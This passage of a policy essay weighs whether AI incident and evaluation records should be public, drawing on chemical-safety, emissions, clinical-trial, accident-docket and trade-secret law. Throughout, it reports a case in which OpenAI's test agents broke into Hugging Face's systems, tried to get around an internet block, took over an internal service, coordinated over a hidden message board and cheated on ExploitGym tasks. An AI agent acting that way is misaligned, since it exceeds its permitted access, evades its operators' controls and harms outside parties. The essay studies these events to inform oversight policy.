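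Even information that the Act protects can be disclosed later. Many confidentiality claims lapse after ten years unless the company justifies an extension, although claims about manufacturing processes have no such limit. The EPA must also disclose protected information if it decides, without weighing the cost to the company, that this is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. In an emergency, a doctor treating someone who has probably been exposed can also get the information.

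Congress had seen companies argue for more secrecy. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018), a 1972 pesticide law had raised the question of whether a whole study could be a trade secret, and the EPA said it could not. The dispute has continued. The environmental group Earthjustice (2012) accused the chemical industry of ignoring the Act's plain words in favour of a test that weighed openness against commercial interests. Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, objects that companies spend millions on these studies and that the EPA misreads section 14 when it publishes them in full.

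People often dispute whether a chemical's identity can stay secret when a study of it is published. A finding of liver damage is of little use to workers who cannot tell whether they handle the chemical. An AI rule would need to settle the same question for models that developers have tested but not yet announced.

### Factory emissions

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can demand records from a polluting company even if the company considers them confidential. The public may see these records unless the company shows that release would reveal methods or processes that qualify as trade secrets, an exception that does not cover emission data.

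The EPA (2025) attaches to its demands a 1991 notice listing what always counts as emission data. The list includes the plant's name and location, the type of pollutant, the rate and concentration of the release, how often it happens and how long it lasts. It also includes a boiler's design capacity, even though a competitor might find that useful. An analyst can use these facts to model where the pollution went and who breathed it, while the plant can keep its production process secret.

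The nearest thing to an emission in AI is what a system does to people and computers outside its developer's control. Under an emissions rule, the public could read what OpenAI's agents did on Hugging Face's systems, but not how OpenAI trained them. The legal definition of emission data also covers what a plant had permission to emit, so that readers can compare the permitted amount with the actual one. For an agent, this would mean publishing the limits its operator had set. The rule would suit incidents much better than near misses. For example, the failed attempt on 8 May to get around an internet block would stay private, because nothing got out.

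### Clinical trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, has published clinical data from companies' applications since October 2016. According to the EMA's *Clinical data publication*, anyone with an account can read a company's summaries and each study's full report, plan, and statistical methods. The EMA also publishes data on medicines it rejects and applications that companies withdraw. The EMA wants to avoid duplicate trials, earn public trust, and let academics reassess the data.

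The European Medicines Agency (EMA) hides details that could identify patients. A company can also ask to black out commercially confidential passages, but it must justify each redaction, and the EMA generally does not consider clinical data confidential. The agency also publishes the company's explanation of how it anonymized patients and how much this reduced the data's usefulness. AI developers could publish a similar explanation whenever they shorten a transcript.

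PTC Therapeutics and a veterinary drug company took the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to court over documents it had decided to release, arguing that whole reports should count as confidential (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020). The court disagreed and held that the EMA could examine each document individually. A company that wanted to keep a passage secret had to identify it and explain what harm its release would cause; a general warning about misuse was not enough. The EMA took the judgment to mean that transparency must be the rule, with narrow exceptions.

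The case was about documents that outsiders had requested. *Showcasing EMA's Clinical Data Publication and use by researchers* (Henry-Eude, 2025), a set of slides, shows that the agency's routine publication runs under a separate policy, so the court did not rule on it directly. The court's reasoning still matters for AI because the same EU access law applies to the Commission's AI Office, which receives evaluation results from developers. The AI Office could review those results passage by passage. But the judgment allows an institution to use a general presumption of confidentiality where one applies, and developers could also cite the AI Act's own confidentiality article.

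Routine publication also takes work. In the policy's first year, the EMA covered 54 applications and had to discuss redactions with the company for each one. In December 2022 its board agreed to suspend publication for everything except COVID-19 medicines. The agency later resumed, starting with new medicines that its expert committee assessed from September 2023. Kirkegaard (2025), a consultant to drug companies, reports that the policy has covered a wider range of applications since April 2025. An AI register could stall in the same way if its staff could not keep up.

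The EMA excludes reports of side effects in individual patients from this programme and handles access to them under a different policy. The programme is therefore a better guide to publishing evaluation results than incident records.

### Accident dockets

The best model for incident records is the public docket, the file that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens on each accident it investigates. The regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the docket to include factual information about the accident. It must also include any findings that the companies involved have proposed, so readers can see how an airline or manufacturer wants the Board to interpret the evidence.

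The NTSB opens the docket after investigators have gathered most of the facts but before they analyse them, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. The docket contains no conclusions about the cause. The docket on Atlas Air Flight 3591, a cargo plane that crashed in February 2019, opened with more than 3,000 pages of factual reports, including flight data and a transcript of the cockpit recording.

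Under the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may never publish cockpit audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. This protects the privacy of people who may have been speaking in their last moments and still gives the public the facts. The Board also withholds passenger lists and companies' trade secrets, according to its *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*, but it can release a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company a chance to comment.

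AI has recently weakened one of these protections. Some dockets contained images of cockpit sound frequencies, which investigators use to study engine noise and alarms. The NTSB's *Docket Status* acknowledged that people had used these images to reconstruct approximate cockpit audio, including from the crash of UPS Flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky. The Board took its whole docket system offline. By 30 May 2026 it had restored most files but was still reviewing 41, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). A public AI record would have the same weakness, since nobody can withdraw a published transcript once a better tool can recover what its editors removed.

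A public docket for the Hugging Face case could have opened in August with the logs, alerts, test settings and staff interviews. Californians would not have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish. The state's lawyers could also have used the file, which is why advocates of confidential reporting would oppose the docket.

### Is a capability evaluation like a toxicity study?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or making a pathogen. Like a toxicity study, it measures a product's potential to hurt people who may never have bought it. The company selling the product usually runs or pays for both kinds of study and has a financial interest in a reassuring result, so readers need to see the method before they can trust the conclusion.

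The resemblance is also weaker because a chemical's toxicity stays much the same between batches, while a model's behaviour can change sharply with its instructions and surrounding software, as OpenAI's tests after the break-in showed. A published score could soon be out of date, so developers would have to repeat the test when the product changes.

Publication can also spoil an AI test, because a model trained on published test questions can score well without having the underlying ability. Rats react to a solvent in the same way whether or not earlier results are public. Unlike rats, AI agents can also cheat, as ExploitGym's did, so a reader would need to know how the evaluators had checked for cheating.

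The most serious difference is that an evaluation file may include a working attack. A poisoner could learn from a toxicity study which substance to use, but would usually still have to obtain it. A transcript of an agent breaking into a server may contain everything a reader needs to repeat the break-in. Section 14(b) has exceptions for commercial secrets but none for this kind of danger, so an AI version would need to add one.

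An evaluation is more like a toxicity study when it measures what the product itself does to bystanders, such as how often a model attacks other people's systems without being told to. Other evaluations measure what a malicious user could do with the model, such as whether it can write an exploit on request. The right to know is stronger for the first kind, and the results are usually safer to publish.

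### What a chemical-style rule would release

A rule modelled on section 14(b) might read as follows:

If a developer gives the authority a study of a model's potential to harm people, anyone may obtain a copy of the study and its underlying results. The authority cannot withhold the study as a trade secret, but it must remove passages that reveal how the developer trained or built the model. These rules apply to any model on the market, and to any unreleased model that the law requires the developer to test or report.

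Suppose OpenAI had submitted a full report on an ExploitGym run. The table shows what a reader would get under this rule, and what would change if lawmakers exempted information that would make an attack easier or ruin a test.

| Part of the report | Rule copied from section 14(b) | With the added exception |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name and version | Released | Released |
| Number and type of tasks, including the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved | Released | Released |
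| Result for each task | Released | Released, with a code in place of each task's content |
| Safeguards, computing power and internet access during the test | Released | Released, without details that would help someone get past a safeguard |
| Checks for cheating, and what they found | Released | Released |
| Prompt and software that guided the agents | Probably released, but disputed | The same, without working attack instructions |
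| Agents' transcripts | Released, apart from passages about training | Released without working exploits |
| Tasks and their solutions | Released | Withheld while the test is in use |
| Training data and methods | Withheld | Withheld |

Most of the dispute would be over the prompt and the transcripts. A developer could call the prompt part of how it builds its product, and a requester would reply that the prompt is a condition of the test, like the dose in a toxicity study. The requester has the better argument if the company wrote the prompt only for the test, but a weaker one if a commercial product uses the same instructions.

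OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. Under the rule, OpenAI would have to show that a particular passage revealed how it trained or built the model, instead of relying on that general claim. It might succeed with some passages, and it might also challenge the rule as a taking of its property.

This rule would release only what the authority already has. California and New York will receive short incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, so publishing their files would not reveal a full evaluation. A company could also avoid a bad result by never running the test. To address this, the chemicals law lets the EPA order companies to run tests. An AI law would need to grant a similar power and require companies to submit the complete report.

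### What open AI records can show now

Without such a law, the public depends mostly on records that volunteers, researchers and an international organisation have built from outside the companies.

#### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report of harm, and human editors review it. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, put the total at 6,173 reports in May. Reports far outnumber incidents because several news articles may describe the same event. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, or more than four reports per incident. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026, which brought the numbering to Incident 1361.

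The database is useful for showing that a type of harm exists and for giving examples. It can also influence public debate more than its editors might expect. Four days after one of its blog posts described deepfake fraud as a "default business model", the *Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, take this as a sign that people badly want such judgements and that someone needs to make them carefully.

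#### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and less selective record, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Software finds them in news coverage and AI writes the summaries. This lets the monitor cover events in many countries soon after they happen, including events that English-speaking volunteers might miss.

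The monitor's total is a poor measure of how much harm AI has done. The entries for 10 November cover a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid, but also a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The monitor labels the last two as hazards, or events that could plausibly lead to harm. The software can also misclassify events. The OECD reported that, in tests, the version used before November 2024 identified incidents with about 90 per cent accuracy on standard measures but scored only 57 per cent at naming the type of harm.

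#### FLARE-AI

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. Users answer between six and 30 questions, depending on the case. The tool turns their answers into a standard, machine-readable report and suggests which developers, security bodies and databases should get it. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on a dozen models no longer has to fill in a separate form for each one.

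The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems, which collected different information and had different rules for sharing it. The tool launched as a demonstration, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Even when complete, it will mainly collect what outsiders can see, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to report the message board in May.

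#### Why the logs and causes are missing

News-based databases begin with visible harm. A journalist can interview a victim and quote a company's statement, but the company holds the logs that would explain the event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: records of the agent's activity (including its chain of thought), documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. This material can be sensitive, so companies rarely volunteer it.

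Without detailed records of an incident, several explanations may fit the same event. If an agent emails private data to a stranger, the cause could be its training, a malicious instruction on a web page, or a misreading of the user's request, and each needs a different fix. Even the developer may struggle to identify the cause. When a 2025 update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the relevant records and give them to investigators on request, but do not ask them to publish every log.

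News reports also cannot show whether AI is becoming safer. Abraham and colleagues explain that a rise in reports could mean systems fail more often, more people use them, or journalists have become more interested. Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, and they took an average of 170 days to appear.

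### If publicity deters reporting

Supporters of a public record argue that the law can make reporting compulsory, in reply to the objection that companies will report less if everyone can read what they submit. Factories already have to report their emissions, and California requires self-driving car companies to report collisions. Stein and colleagues add that voluntary schemes depend on goodwill, so the companies that supply the most information may not be typical.

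This reply works best when someone can check what developers report, but outsiders cannot watch their internal tests. The Clean Air Act addresses a similar problem by letting the EPA inspect plants, run its own tests and examine company records. An AI authority would need comparable powers, and developers would have to preserve their logs. Otherwise the companies that kept the worst records would appear safest. The US medical device database, which combines compulsory reporting with publication, gives some idea of how such a system works in practice.

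Governments could begin a public register with AI failures in their own offices, without waiting for companies to volunteer reports. McGregor observes that governments use AI extensively and so have a direct interest in collecting records of accidents and malfunctions. Contracts with suppliers might, however, restrict what an agency could publish.

Legal compulsion is better at getting facts than at getting people to be candid. A law can make OpenAI hand over the alert of 27 June, but it can't make an engineer explain frankly why nobody stopped the test. Public investigators can at least ask. US accident dockets already include transcripts of interviews with aviation witnesses, which anyone can read, although readers can't tell what the witnesses chose to leave out.

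## The case for leaving the records with the companies

People who want to leave the records with the companies argue that compulsory disclosure would give public investigators less to ask about, since they can question an engineer about a test only if the company ran it and kept the results. Good tests of dangerous abilities and honest studies of why a system failed are expensive. If rivals can read them for free, the company that paid for them has less reason to fund more. Proponents also say that developers already share what other developers need without a law requiring it.

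### What the companies argue

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has put the case most bluntly, in a lawsuit against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint as calling datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, a later motion said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how such companies build their models. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports the motion's prediction that enforcement would "gut the AI industry".

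xAI was writing about training data, but its reasoning extends to test records, since a list of what one company tried and abandoned tells a rival where not to spend money. OpenAI has made a milder version of the argument. When it released its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users. Two years later it cited intellectual property when it limited METR's quotations from the agents' reasoning.

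Whether disclosure would discourage testing depends on why the company tests. A developer that sells agents to banks has to know whether those agents break into other people's systems, whoever else sees the results. The argument that disclosure discourages testing is stronger for optional tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure under different set-ups, and a company that had to publish every such result might have preferred not to run the tests. But it would have worried less about a competitor copying the test than about embarrassment or a lawsuit, which have little to do with property.

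### Which records are trade secrets?

US law protects business, technical or similar information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and if it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily find it out. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and California's statute differ in detail but share these requirements. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the information must be secret and must give its owner a competitive advantage because it is secret.

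Parts of OpenAI's file on the break-in would probably have qualified as trade secrets. A monitoring method, a scoring program or a privately written set of test tasks costs money to develop, and a rival that obtained one would save that expense. A root-cause analysis might qualify too. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, protection also covers "negative" information, such as expensive research proving that a process does not work. OpenAI's finding that impossible tasks may have pushed its agents towards cheating fitted that description, but it ceased to be secret when the company published it in August.

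Other parts would fail the test. OpenAI cannot claim Hugging Face's logs as its own secret, because they are another company's observations. Knowing that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June would not help a rival build a better model. Keeping that secret would have spared OpenAI blame but given it no technical advantage.

Transcripts are hard to classify because they mix commercially valuable information with a record of what an agent did to other people's systems. A competitor could use the agent's written reasoning to train its own model, but the same transcript also lists the commands the agent ran on someone else's machines. The case for keeping evaluation scores secret is weak, since developers advertise the good ones, although rivals could learn what is coming from an unreleased model's score. A red-team finding may be more useful to an attacker than to a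 competitor, in which case the developer's best argument for withholding it is that disclosure would create a security risk.

Trade secret status also protects companies less than they sometimes imply. It lets the owner sue someone who steals or leaks the information. It does not let the owner refuse a court order or a regulator's lawful demand, though a judge can limit who sees the document. The 2016 Act also protects an employee who reveals a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Companies therefore rely on constitutional arguments when they want to stop a government from publishing their secrets.

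### When publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the government publishes a company's trade secret, it destroys the secrecy that made the information valuable, even though the company still has its files.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Federal law required Monsanto to register each of its pesticides with the EPA and to submit studies of their effects on health and the environment. The law also allowed the EPA to release much of this data and to use it when considering a rival's application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies, and it sued over these provisions.

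The Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. It then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each study, and the answer depended on the date:

- **Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide law did not mention how the EPA could use or disclose the data. Nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy, so disclosure took nothing from it.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. If the EPA broke that promise, it might have to pay.
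- **From 1 October 1978**, the amended law told companies in advance what the EPA could use and release. A company that still submitted its data, in exchange for permission to sell the pesticide, had accepted those terms.

Even for the data from 1972 to 1978, the Court would not block disclosure, and Monsanto could only claim compensation afterwards.

The date of an AI disclosure law would matter for the same reason. If a legislature announces that it will publish evaluation results submitted from next year, a developer cannot easily claim that it expected secrecy. Publishing records that were already submitted is riskier. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so if the state later published a developer's past report, the developer could compare itself to Monsanto in 1975. The comparison isn't exact, because SB 53 lets officials share reports with other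 parts of government, but a careful legislature would still publish only future reports.

#### What does the company get in return?

Monsanto got a registration in exchange for its data. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court considered a law with no such exchange. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. The companies said rivals could use the lists to copy their recipes.

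The court struck down the law as an uncompensated taking. According to the lead opinion, the companies had always guarded their recipes, publication would destroy the recipes' value, and Massachusetts offered nothing in return except permission to keep selling a lawful product. The state had also shown little evidence that the lists would make anyone healthier. The Supreme Court later gave some support to the point about permission in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit.

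AI developers are closer to the tobacco companies on this point, because they do not need a federal licence to release a model. A legislature could strengthen its position by offering something of value, such as a government contract or the safe harbour that advocates of confidential reporting want. It could also limit publication to facts that bear directly on safety. A list of alerts a company missed would more clearly help prevent the next break-in than a list of flavourings would help prevent cancer.

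A more recent decision favours disclosure. In 2018 Oregon required drug makers to explain large price increases and to report their costs and profits. The state must post most of this online, but it may publish a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the industry's claim that every use of this exception would be a taking. The court's territory includes California, so the decision matters more to most AI developers than the Massachusetts ruling does.

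The drug makers challenged the law as a whole before Oregon had published any trade secrets. A company whose valuable secret is published could still bring its own claim. The industry has also petitioned the Supreme Court, asking whether companies in heavily regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). xAI filed a brief supporting the drug makers, and in June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) describes the possible effect on other industries.

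### Records in federal hands

A developer that voluntarily gives a record to a federal agency also has to worry about freedom of information requests. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. For decades, most courts asked whether release would cause substantial competitive harm before accepting that information was confidential.

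The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices thought the government should also have to show genuine harm from release.

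OpenAI could therefore send NIST a private root-cause analysis, get a promise of confidentiality, and be fairly confident that a journalist would not obtain it. The ruling weakens the argument that developers need a new secrecy law before they can talk frankly to federal agencies. But it would not stop regulators or plaintiffs from using the analysis, and companies usually fear them more than journalists. The ruling also offers less protection when federal evaluators run their own tests, because Exemption 4 covers information that the government obtains from someone else. An agency might have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for classified information.

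Congress can decide in advance that certain safety data will be public even if the owner objects, as it did for studies of chemicals. *Argus Leader* interprets the word "confidential" in one statute and does not give companies a constitutional right to secrecy.

### Is compelled disclosure compelled speech?

xAI's lawsuit adds an objection that would apply even if a record contained no trade secrets. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak, and xAI says that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, its chatbot.

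The law at issue, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they include personal information. It has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Much of the case depends on how strictly the courts should examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it, which states rarely manage. The intermediate test for commercial speech requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts apply a more relaxed test to some disclosures of purely factual and uncontroversial information about products.

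On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so.

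xAI's takings argument did worse. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, but had not said what was distinctive about its own. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but xAI had to identify the secret and had offered mostly hypotheticals. A developer that objected to publishing an incident file would face the same demand to point to particular passages.

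xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in force. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replied that xAI still had not named a specific secret that it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand such information ends. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the ruling will not necessarily settle the constitutional questions.

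Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that xAI's speech arguments could also undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection. He doubts the claim that training data summaries necessarily reveal trade secrets, because OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing. But he notes that AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, before the law existed, which makes the takings claim stronger than it would be against a rule for future models. SB 53 reduces the risk of such a claim by letting companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

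The ruling gives limited support to making companies publish incident records. Bernal relied on the public's interest in comparing products, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, using a set-up that was not for sale. A state that made OpenAI publish an account of the incident would need another argument for treating the account as commercial speech, or would have to show that its interest in safety justified the requirement under a stricter test. Bernal also distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly from laws that make it report to the government. A law that has an authority collect and publish the records may therefore be easier to defend in court than one that makes companies publish their own.

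The form of the record could matter too, because an order to hand over existing logs requires little or no new speech, while an order to explain why the safeguards failed requires the company to write something new. Oregon's drug law similarly required a narrative of the reasons for a price increase. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement, but Judge Carlos Bea dissented because he thought it compelled non-commercial speech. The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review that part of the decision as well.

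### How Waymo kept its safety procedures secret

In 2021 Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for permission to deploy them. The application described what its cars do in an emergency and how the company analyses collisions. That October, someone whose name never became public asked the department for the records.

O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior court decision provides roadmap for protecting trade secret information* (2022) reports that the department let Waymo black out what the company considered trade secrets. When the requester challenged some of the redactions, the department told Waymo it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise. Waymo sued in January 2022. According to a TechCrunch article reposted on Slashdot, the company argued that disclosure would have a "chilling effect across the industry" because companies would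 no longer feel safe sharing information with the department.

Waymo won a preliminary injunction in February. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) identifies the requester's failure to join the case as a key factor in the result. Nobody with a strong interest in publication was there to answer Waymo, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a well-argued case for release would fare. It also doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a state trial court.

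The case does show how an ordinary records law can favour the company. A business with a valuable permit will pay lawyers to defend its redactions, while a member of the public may not want to spend money or give up anonymity to oppose them. An AI disclosure law could correct this by making an official responsible for arguing the public's side. It could also require a set list of facts to be made public, as California does with collisions in self-driving tests, and leave the company's methods for handling them private.

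### What a legislature could still require

None of these cases is a serious obstacle to a law requiring companies to make and keep incident records, or to give them to an authority that keeps them confidential. A company could object to the cost, or argue that a demand for explanations went too far. But the takings cases concern what happens to a secret once the government has it, and an authority that protects a secret leaves most of its value intact. Those who want the records to remain company property would have to defeat such a law politically.

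Publishing the facts of an incident also looks defensible. It would be hard to defend as trade secrets what the agents did, when they did it, whose systems they entered and which alerts fired. Companies have stronger constitutional objections to publishing test tasks, monitoring methods or detailed analyses of failure. A legislature could prepare for those objections by giving notice, covering only future submissions, and making a company justify each claim of secrecy. The Supreme Court could still narrow these options if it takes the Oregon case.

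Oregon's experience suggests that administration could be a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 claims of trade secrecy in 1,112 reports. By December 2023 they had made more than 10,500, according to the industry's figures in the Ninth Circuit's opinion. The state had the power to publish trade secrets in the public interest but had never done so. An AI authority with a small staff could easily end up in the same position, and its register would then contain mainly what companies were willing to release.

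### Sharing by agreement

Leaving the records with the companies would be easier to defend if they reliably told one another about dangerous failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs the main channel for this among the largest developers. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their systems, threats against them, and worrying new capabilities.

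In this sort of exchange, a company can tell five others about a jailbreak before attackers learn of it, without proving that the event meets a legal definition. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes a similar voluntary route to government, through which a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or early red-team findings. Such an exchange would be "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". That makes it easy for a company to start sharing information, but also to leave out whatever would embarrass it.

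#### What SAFE would require

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), has firmer rules. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its models' role in the break-in. The draft came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, and contributors from Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped write it (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026).

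Under the draft, members would have to report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. If staff believed that the agents were working in a simulation, that "may explain an incident, but it does not remove the duty to report it", according to the draft as quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

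The draft sets these deadlines, according to Axios and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*:

- tell the affected organisation as soon as possible
- tell exposed customers within 72 hours
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days
- publish preliminary facts within 30 days, when appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE members would preserve prompts, traces of what each agent did, its calls to software tools, and its identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and turn them into recommended controls, tests and detection rules. Its governance is meant to be independent of any single vendor. Government agencies could take part, but only as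 "non-controlling observers".

The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have been reportable. If the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, SAFE would have received a confidential report by 24 July and the public would have had preliminary facts by 19 August, a week before OpenAI's full technical report. It is less certain that the earlier warnings would have been reportable. When the agents took over a service inside OpenAI on 26 June, they had not yet entered another organisation's systems, so the event might have counted only as a near miss. The evidence rule would have helped in either case, because investigators would have had a right to expect the prompt that OpenAI left out of its report.

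The draft offers no safe harbour. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff could demand the logs that a member preserved for SAFE. This is fairer to injured people than a broad privilege, but it still gives lawyers reason to offer their usual advice to write less down. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but he said this before any of them had filed a damaging report about itself.

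SAFE does not appear to be in use yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in early September, and no later announcement of its adoption has emerged. The alliance also lacked some major AI companies at its launch in July. Amazon and Visa had joined by August, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, but *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members at launch. Those three companies' agents and tests would produce many of the most useful reports.

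#### Who chooses what to share?

Critics of voluntary sharing object that it lets the company with the most to hide decide what everyone else learns. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* makes this point about training data, arguing that the companies building AI systems "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". The Institute's brief in the xAI case asks courts to be lenient in reviewing laws that require disclosure of accurate facts about commercial products. The objection is stronger for incidents in internal tests, which customers cannot observe.

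Defenders reply that mandatory reporting can produce less information than voluntary disclosure. California's incident form requires very little detail. OpenAI published a long technical report on the break-in, even though LawAI thinks it "far from clear" that the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois covered it. By contrast, OpenAI complied with the training data law by listing broad sources such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data, which gives competitors very little information and concerned customers not much more.

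This reply is right about badly designed forms, but it does less to show that companies would be as open if left alone. OpenAI wrote its long report after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, 15 state attorneys general had demanded the evidence, and METR had started reading the transcripts. When one of OpenAI's teams first noticed agents using a message board in late May, the company had an agreement with its largest competitors to share this kind of warning. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI used that agreement.

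## Whether confidentiality brings more reports and more learning

OpenAI's agreement with its competitors already offered a private channel for warnings, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether anyone used it to discuss the message board. Advocates of confidential safety reporting expect a legal guarantee of confidentiality to bring in more reports. Supporters of a public record reply that people can't learn from reports they never see. Both could be right, because confidentiality could increase the number of reports while limiting how many people learn from each one.

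### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 comparable events happen at AI developers in a year. Under an open system, lawyers advise caution and developers file only 20 reports, but everyone who could act on a report reads it. Under a confidential system, developers file 60 reports, and the lessons reach a share *s* of the people who could act on them.

If an open system receives 20 reports and a confidential one receives 60, the confidential system may still produce less learning, because its lessons may reach fewer of the people who could use them. Learning can be measured as the number of reports multiplied by the share of those people who get the lessons. The open system reaches everyone and scores 20 × 1 = 20. The confidential system reaches a share *s* and scores 60 × *s*, which is more than 20 only if *s* is more than a third.

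Whether a safety body could reach a third of the people able to act on a warning depends on the failure. Nearly everyone who could have acted on a warning about hidden message boards works for a developer or a testing firm, so a short mailing list would cover them. Reaching a third would be harder for a weakness in agents that thousands of banks and hospitals use.

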